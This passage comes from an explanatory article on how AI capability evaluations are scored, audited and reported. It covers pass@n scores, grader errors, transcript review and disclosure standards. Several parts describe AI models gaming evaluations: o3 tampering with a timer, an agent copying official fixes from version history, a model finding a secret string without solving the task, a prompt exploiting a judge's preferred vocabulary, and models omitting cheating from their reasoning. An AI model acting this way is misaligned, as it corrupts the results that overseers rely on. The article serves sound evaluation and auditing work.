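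A correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the new ones. Lee and colleagues show that a correction can work on a different mix of answers as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this assumption can fail badly. He compared two models on biology questions, using Youden's index to measure how well a judge told right answers from wrong ones. One judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than chance, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

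Evaluators should therefore measure f separately for each model. They also shouldn't apply a value measured on ordinary wrong answers to the winners alone, because selection favours wrong answers that the grader passes, which makes them far more common among the winners.

### Read the transcripts

Most graders check only the result of a run. The transcript, the full record of the run, can show that the model looked up the solution or changed the tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, explains how to review transcripts when there are too many to read.

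#### Which ones to read

For a many-attempt score, the most important transcripts to check are successes on tasks that the model solves only once or twice in many attempts, because a single false success changes the task from a failure to a pass. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking successes with suspiciously few steps, extreme scores, tasks whose results vary a lot between attempts, and hard tasks solved by a model that fails easier ones. AISI searched 6,390 transcripts from its cyber tasks for runs in which the model wrote fewer than two messages, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

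A small sample can easily miss rare problems. A random sample of 30 successes has a 96% chance of including at least one false success if 10% of all successes are false, but only a 26% chance if 1% are.

#### Using AI reviewers

People usually need AI reviewers to narrow the search for cheating. CAISI's system gives three models the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat with examples. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then removed the false alarms and refined the rules. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, because they had been flagging legitimate solutions as cheating.

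Dubois and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may start doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it, or report things that aren't in it. They recommend asking the reviewer to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and to cite the exact lines that support the verdict. AISI got more reliable results by checking one message at a time than by submitting whole transcripts.

People then need to test the reviewers on transcripts that weren't used to write the rules, including some that the reviewers didn't flag. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, an AI reviewer looking for refusals agreed with human labels on 99% of 400 transcripts, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues caution that current reviewers do better with explicit signs of gaming than with subtle ones, and they leave open how many transcripts a proper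 test needs.

Cost is rarely a good reason to skip this check. AISI paid about £30 to ask one question about 90 long transcripts, so asking it about all 6,390 would cost around £2,100. Kirgis and colleagues add that evaluators should count how many flagged runs succeeded, because cheating in a failed run doesn't inflate the score.

#### Scores that are too low

Transcripts can also show that a model is more capable than its score suggests. One model in AISI's review refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs, so AISI couldn't tell whether it could solve those tasks.

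Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average rate of success on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. But the researchers began with tasks that almost every model failed, a method more likely to find graders that reject right answers than graders that accept wrong ones. An evaluator who wants an unbiased correction has to look for both kinds of error.

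### Tune on one set of tasks and report on another

Choosing a prompt is also a form of selection. A developer who tries many prompts and reports the best score will probably overstate how well that prompt performs, even with a perfect grader. The developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt, tools, temperature, selector and pass mark on one set of tasks, then running the final version once on another set.

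Using half the tasks for tuning leaves only half for the final score, which makes the score's random error about 1.4 times as large. The two sets also stay separate only as long as nobody uses the reporting set to make changes. If a developer sees a poor result on the reporting set, adjusts the prompt and tries again, that set has become a second tuning set.

New tasks won't expose a prompt that exploits a grader weakness common to all tasks. Wahi describes an automatically revised prompt that adopted vocabulary an AI judge favored. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. New tasks graded by the same judge would have shown the same false improvement, so the final score also needs an independent grader.

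### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent can fix 73% of the faults in a set of 100 programs. The agent makes 20 attempts at each fault. An AI judge reads the attempted fixes, and the agent submits the first one that the judge passes. The judge's verdict also determines whether the fault counts as fixed in the reported score. The developer tried 12 prompts and reported the score from the best one.

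The auditors first run the chosen prompt on 100 new faults of the same kind, and the score falls to 66%. Luck in choosing the prompt could explain this drop. If all 12 prompts were equally good and each score had a standard error of 4.5 points, the best score would be about 7 points too high on average.

Next, they write tests that neither the developer nor the agent has seen, and run them on all 2,000 attempts.

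| Attempts | Random attempt, judge | Selected attempt, judge | Random attempt, hidden tests | Selected attempt, hidden tests | At least one success, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | 66% | 6% | 19% | 23% |

The judge's pass@n isn't in the table because it equals the judge's score for the selected attempt. The judge and the hidden tests differ by 4 points with one attempt and by 47 with 20. Selection does find better fixes, since the success rate on the hidden tests triples, but most of the improvement in the judge's scores is false.

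The auditors then run the judge again on its 66 winners, and 55 pass, but only 19 pass the hidden tests. About 11 of the winners were therefore selected because of noise in the judge's grading, and 36 contain errors that the judge repeatedly misses. Running the judge twice on every fix would help a little, but most of the faulty fixes would still pass.

Programmers compare each of the 66 winners with a random attempt at the same fault. They accept only the winner in 12 cases, only the random attempt in one, both in five and neither in 48. The 12 to 1 split is strong evidence that selection helps. But they accept just 17 winners in total, because two that passed the hidden tests broke something the tests didn't cover.

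The auditors also give the agent 20 faults that no change to the program can fix. The judge passes 16 of the 400 attempts, a false accept rate of 4%, but it passes at least one attempt on 11 of the 20 faults. On the real faults, the judge's average pass rate is 9.75%, so the corrected rate is (9.75 − 4)/96, or 6%. The corrected pass@20 is 23%. Both corrected figures match the hidden test results. Without the hidden tests, the auditors would have to rely on those 400 attempts, which are compatible with false accept rates from about 2.3% to 6.4%. The corrected pass@20 could then be anything from zero to 46%.

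Finally, the auditors turn to the transcripts. Of the 120 attempts that passed the hidden tests, 100 were on ten faults that the agent fixes about half the time. The other 20 were spread over 13 faults that it seldom fixes, and the auditors read all 20. In five of them, on four different faults, the agent had found the official fix in the program's version history. The copied fixes work, so neither the hidden tests nor the programmers could have caught them. Counting these five attempts as failures lowers the average only from 6.0% to 5.8%, but it lowers pass@20 from 23% to 19% and the success rate of the selected fixes from 19% to 16%.

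The auditors conclude that the agent and its judge produce a working fix of their own for about 16% of faults, or 14% by the programmers' stricter standard. With only 100 faults tested, the true figure for faults of this kind could be from 9% to 25%. This is still much better than a single attempt, so the developer is right to use selection, but the claimed 73% is too high by a factor of more than four. A customer who relies on the judge would receive 47 fixes that don't work along with the 19 that do.

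### When the checks themselves go wrong

AI judges may share biases because developers train them on similar data. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. An evaluator can measure the overlap between two judges by giving the second one the wrong answers that the first one passed and counting how many it passes too. A different kind of grader, such as a test that runs the code or a laboratory measurement, is more likely to make different mistakes.

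Experts may be unable to judge the answers, especially when a model works at or beyond the limits of what people know. If so, finding that experts had no preference doesn't show that selection failed. Evaluators can test the experts by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong. If the experts can't tell those apart, their other verdicts are weak evidence. A physical test or a proof that a computer can check may still show whether the selected answers are better. If no such check is possible, the evaluator can report a selection gain but has no basis for claiming a quality gain.

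Reviewers also miss faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in transcripts from customer-facing agents. It points out that a reported fault rate of 0% is uninformative about the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the transcripts. If those labels show that the judge catches 20% of faults, finding none in 1,000 transcripts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Cheating can be harder to spot than ordinary faults. Models often leave it out of their written reasoning, so reviewers need to check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

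Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that AI review of transcripts just moves the problem of unreliable grading to the AI reviewer. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than completing the task. This is convincing for behaviour such as opening a forbidden file, but less convincing when the reviewer has to decide whether an unusual solution is legitimate, because that may take as much skill as the task itself.

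In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the most serious objection to strict checks is that they may reject real successes. A developer might then underestimate a model and release it without enough protection. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of METR's tasks by 16%, and an overly strict tolerance that understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on another benchmark by 17%. Rules about what models may do during a test can also be too strict. CAISI used to forbid models on CVE-Bench from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, but now lets them download the program's source code, as human researchers often do.

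Evaluators should therefore test their graders on right answers as well as wrong ones, and read some of the failures. If the hidden tests in the worked audit rejected a fifth of working fixes, the estimate would rise from 16% to 20%. When such doubts remain, the evaluator can report a strict figure and a lenient one. People need to examine the disputed runs individually only if the lenient figure would change the decision.

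## What do published evaluations report, and what should they state?

Few people can audit an AI model's evaluation. Most see only the model's *system card*, the report that its developer publishes with it, or a headline about that report. To interpret a score, they need to know how many attempts the model had, whether one success was enough, who or what selected the answer, and why the evaluator chose that measure.

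### What developers have reported

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their models for cyber, biological and AI research risks, but they have counted attempts in different ways.

Developers have often used many-attempt scores for cyber tests. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 5 to 30 attempts, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. For the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported pass@12.

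It is reasonable to count a hacking challenge as solved after one success, but the score is hard to interpret when the number of attempts varies. A challenge that the model solves 5% of the time has a 23% chance of counting as solved with 5 attempts and a 79% chance with 30.

A fixed n avoids that problem, though pass@12 alone leaves the average uncertain. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of the three developers' reports, notes that OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 70% on professional-level hacking challenges. If 70% is a pass@12 score, the average could be anywhere from about 6% to 70%. AI Lab Watch's main complaint is that OpenAI didn't state what score would indicate a dangerous capability. Without that threshold, readers can't check OpenAI's conclusion, whatever n is.

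Anthropic's 2025 post *Building AI for cyber defenders* reports two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. The model reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities when it could spend $2 on each. Anthropic then removed the spending limit, because real attackers seldom face one, and allowed 30 tries per vulnerability. The success rate rose to 66.7%. The 30 tries cost about $45 in total, or $1.50 each, which is less than the original $2 limit, so the extra tries probably account for more of the rise than the removal of the limit. Readers can judge this for themselves because Anthropic published both scores, the number of tries, the cost and its reason for allowing more tries.

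#### AI research tasks

According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind originally did the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

AI Lab Watch prefers several attempts because people can often try many times and easily pick the best output. This argument is good for tasks such as speeding up a program, where anyone can measure the result. But METR caught o3 tampering with the timer on this kind of task, so evaluators should check the winning runs separately when a many-attempt score is almost five times the single-attempt score.

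Differences in the number of attempts could also explain why evaluators disagree. On part of METR's RE-Bench, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic elicited the model's abilities less well. Anthropic stated only that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's recalculation shows that changing the number of attempts can produce a gap at least this large, so readers need to know how each evaluator combined its runs.

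Anthropic had previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries (pass@10). It intended this as an early warning, rather than as a way to account for attackers who retry, because it expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. Ten tries are too few for a reliable warning, though, because a model with a 10% success rate fails all ten 35% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 29 tries.

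#### Biology

Most of the biological tests that AI Lab Watch describes are written. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, and Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests. The average score suits such tests better than pass@n, which rewards repeated guessing.

The more serious gap was in explaining how the results related to risk. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four tests. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

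All these examples concern models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to any particular system card from 2026. But omitting details is still widespread. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt. These omissions were most common in developers' own reports.

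The results came from a community database, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports. But Reuel and colleagues' check didn't cover the number of attempts, so a result could pass without stating n. Readers can seldom find the missing details elsewhere, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

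### How the number of attempts changes a headline

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set in one fixed-budget run, and reportedly solved 5 across all attempts. A mathematician who wants solutions can use the higher figure, because a correct solution is equally useful however many attempts it took. The lower figure is better for comparing models, since a rival might also have solved more problems with extra runs. The higher figure would be more informative if the number of attempts were stated, because the three additional solutions could have taken a few more runs or hundreds.

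#### A gold medal with 10,000 submissions

OpenAI tested a version of its o1 model on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

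In the 50-submission test, the model wrote many more than 50 programs for each problem. OpenAI chose which ones to submit using the contest's public tests, tests written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It estimated that choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 points, so the selection method added 57. Raising the submission limit added another 149 points because the contest's judging system then identified the good programs. Contestants can't use the judging system this way, so it would be misleading to call the higher score "gold medal level".

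The higher score was still a useful sign of how a later model would perform. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that o3 scored about 396 points on the same problems within the 50-submission limit. This fits Anthropic's idea that developers can turn occasional successes into frequent ones, though one case can't show how often that happens.

#### Sixty-four answers against one

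In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. The top Grok 3 scores came from a majority vote over 64 answers. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's 64-answer score. With one attempt each, both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

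The problem with the chart was that it compared one model's 64-answer score with another model's score for a single attempt. The 64-answer score was legitimate in itself, since a user could get the same result by paying for 64 answers.

#### Parallel attempts at software tasks

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model solved 72.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks normally and 80.2% with parallel attempts. For the higher score, Anthropic discarded any attempt that broke the project's visible tests, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Neither step used the benchmark's hidden tests. The extra 7.5 points are therefore much better evidence of a quality gain than a pass@n score would be, because a programmer with the same selector could get them too.

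Mixing the two kinds of score would still misrepresent progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved 77.2% of the tasks without parallel attempts and 82.0% with them. Comparing the old model's parallel score with the new model's ordinary score would show a drop of three points, even though performance rose by 4.5 points without parallel attempts and by 1.8 with them.

### Choosing among model variants

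A developer can also build many variants of a model and report only the best one's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested several variants and published only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting new votes for the winner would remove this error. If the variants differ in quality, the winner's higher score may be justified, but a company that can test 27 variants still has an advantage over one that tests a single model. The website's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that a company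 wasn't treated unfairly just because a rival chose to submit more.

New votes on a tested variant don't measure the released model if the company releases a different one. The Llama 4 variant that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released for download.

In safety testing, a developer may instead have an incentive to report the lowest score. With 27 equally dangerous variants, the *lowest* danger score would be about 20 points too low. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that selective testing of variants could spread to safety evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The standard requires a report to identify the versions tested and state whether any was identical to the released model. If none was, the developer must also estimate how their capabilities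 differ from the released model's to receive full credit. A reader would also need to know how many versions the developer tried before choosing which results to publish.

### When one attempt contains several

Some products make parallel attempts internally, so the one answer a user sees may come from many attempts. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both released in 2025, explore several approaches to a problem at once before answering.

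Suppose a product runs eight attempts internally, each with a 10% chance of success, and always recognises a right answer. It would succeed 57% of the time. An evaluator could correctly report this as the product's pass@1, while the same model making a single attempt would have a pass@1 of 10%. Calculating pass@10 for the product would take 80 internal attempts per task.

Either way of counting can be right, depending on what the evaluation is for. An attacker who uses the product gets all eight internal attempts with each request, so an evaluation of that risk should count each request as one attempt. A researcher who wants to know whether the underlying model has improved should count the internal attempts separately. Companies don't always disclose how many there are, but an evaluator can usually report the price, and often the number of tokens. Both help readers compare a product that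 makes parallel attempts with an ordinary model given several attempts for the same money.

Repeated submissions within one run cause the same confusion. AISI allowed them in its comparison of long and short runs. A report on such a test should state how many runs there were, how many submissions each run allowed, and whether the model learned which answers were wrong.

### What the guidance asks for

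The main guidance on these questions is voluntary, and some of it is still in draft. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, later produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the guide was complete. The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2 and at that time still linked to the initial draft of that document.

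CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026, the centre released a separate draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on that draft until 22 February.

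Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes stricter rules, based on Rabanser and colleagues' research on reliability. The table compares its proposals with the Network's guide and STREAM.

| Detail | International Network | STREAM | Princeton University's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Document it | Report the number of runs for full credit | Run every task several times |
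| How attempts are combined | Document the metric and method | Describe the sampling strategy and give suitable statistics, at minimum | Report the mean and the variance for each task |
| Reason for the choice | Match the method to what the test should measure | Explain the choice of statistics for full credit | Qualify claims by whether a person will check the output |
| Who or what selects | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

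#### The number of attempts

The NIST draft lists the number of trials per test item as one of an evaluation's settings. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. A developer can look for the cause of a repeated failure, but unpredictable failures may make the agent unsafe to use unattended.

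The Princeton group uses five runs per task, which is enough to reveal a lot of inconsistency but provides little information about persistent attackers. If a model fails all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, by the 95% standard used in the earlier examples. A requirement to repeat runs should therefore base the number of runs on the risk model instead of setting one number for every test.

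STREAM doesn't require a developer that reports a best-of-N score to state the number of runs separately, because McCaslin and colleagues consider it implied. The number is implied only if the developer states N and ran the procedure once. For example, a best-of-5 score averaged over ten repetitions uses 50 attempts per question, and its random error depends on the number of repetitions as well as on N.

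#### The method of combining them

The International Network is clearest on this point. It notes that pass@k, majority vote and the mean measure different things, and asks evaluators to document which one they used. But its guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes evaluations of agents, though the Network says many of the practices apply to them. Agents do much of the cyber and software work where the choice between an average and a many-attempt score matters most.

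The Network also suggests the mean for typical performance and "worst-case statistics" for assessing risk. An evaluator could easily misread the second suggestion, because the worst case is the model's lowest score if the danger is that a customer service agent will fail, but its highest score if the danger is that the model will help an attacker. The passage of the NIST draft that the Princeton researchers quote avoids this ambiguity by referring to both best-case and worst-case behaviour.

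"Maximum score" can also mean either the score of the best complete run through the benchmark or the score from taking the best answer to each question across all runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases, since one dangerous answer can be enough to cause harm. Their example uses the best complete run. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and goes through the benchmark ten times, its best complete run would score about 58% on average, while the best answers to each question would score 99.9%.

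#### Who selected the answer

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes sample text for developers to follow. In one example, the evaluator generates five answers to each question and keeps the "highest-scoring response" for the final evaluation. The example doesn't specify how those scores were produced. If they came from the final grader, the result is a pass@5 or best-of-5 score that a user could get only with access to that grader, whereas if they came from a separate reward model, the result is closer to what a user could achieve. STREAM requires a description of the sampling strategy, and the sample text would meet that requirement in either case.

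The same sample allows up to three more answers to any question that scored badly at first. These retries give the model another chance when the grader wrongly rejects an answer, but they don't correct wrong answers the grader has accepted. If the model can't answer a question and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance of a false success rises from 23% with five answers to 34% with eight.

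A sample results table in STREAM, also with invented numbers, shows a model averaging 52.6% over five runs with extra software support, and 63.7% with the same support, a larger budget and best-of-5 selection. Because the budget also changed, a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point increase came from selection. A test with the larger budget but no selection would separate the two effects. McCaslin and colleagues ask for results under different test conditions, but they note that changing the sampling strategy usually isn't enough to meet that requirement.

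### What a report should state

A report needs only a few lines per evaluation to prevent most of these misunderstandings:

- **Risk model:** who might cause harm, how many tries they can afford, and whether they would recognise a success.
- **Attempt:** the token or time limit, the tools, the submissions allowed, and any parallel attempts inside a run.
- **Counts:** the number of tasks, the attempts made at each, the n used in the score, and any runs left out.
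- **Scores:** the average and the many-attempt score side by side, with their uncertainty and the results for each task.
- **Grading:** the selector, the scorer, and the measured false accept rate.
- **Cheating:** how many successful runs cheated, and the score with those runs counted each way.
- **Earlier choices:** how many prompts and model variants the developer tried, and whether the tested model is the released one.

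The following entry describes an imaginary cyber evaluation. The intervals describe the uncertainty about tasks of the same kind.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk model | Attackers with small budgets target poorly defended networks. They can retry and can see whether they got in. |
| Tasks | 40 simulated networks with no active defenders |
| One attempt | One run of up to 5 million tokens, with one submission and no parallel attempts; $6 on average |
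| Attempts made | 50 per task, 2,000 in total, none left out |
| Choice of n | 20, because the attackers in the risk model can spend about $120 per target |
| Average score | 30% (95% interval: 18% to 42%) |
| Pass@20 | 62% (95% interval: 49% to 75%), estimated from the 50 attempts per task |
| Results by task | 45 successes on each of 10 tasks, 20 on each of 6, three on each of 8, one on each of 6, and none on 10 |
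| Cost per success | $20 over all tasks; $300 on the tasks solved once |
| Selector | None, because an attacker would see which attempt worked |
| Scorer | A program that checks for a secret string. It accepted none of 1,000 runs that reviewers had confirmed as failures, so its false accept rate is probably below 0.3%. |
| Cheating | In 12 runs, the model found the string without breaking in. These were four runs on each of three tasks that it never solved honestly, and they count as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the average to 31% and pass@20 to 68%. |
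| Earlier choices | Eight prompts tried on 20 other networks; one model variant tested, identical to the released model but with safeguards off |
| Conclusion | With $120 per target, an attacker would break into about 62% of undefended networks like these. The test doesn't measure success against active defenders. |
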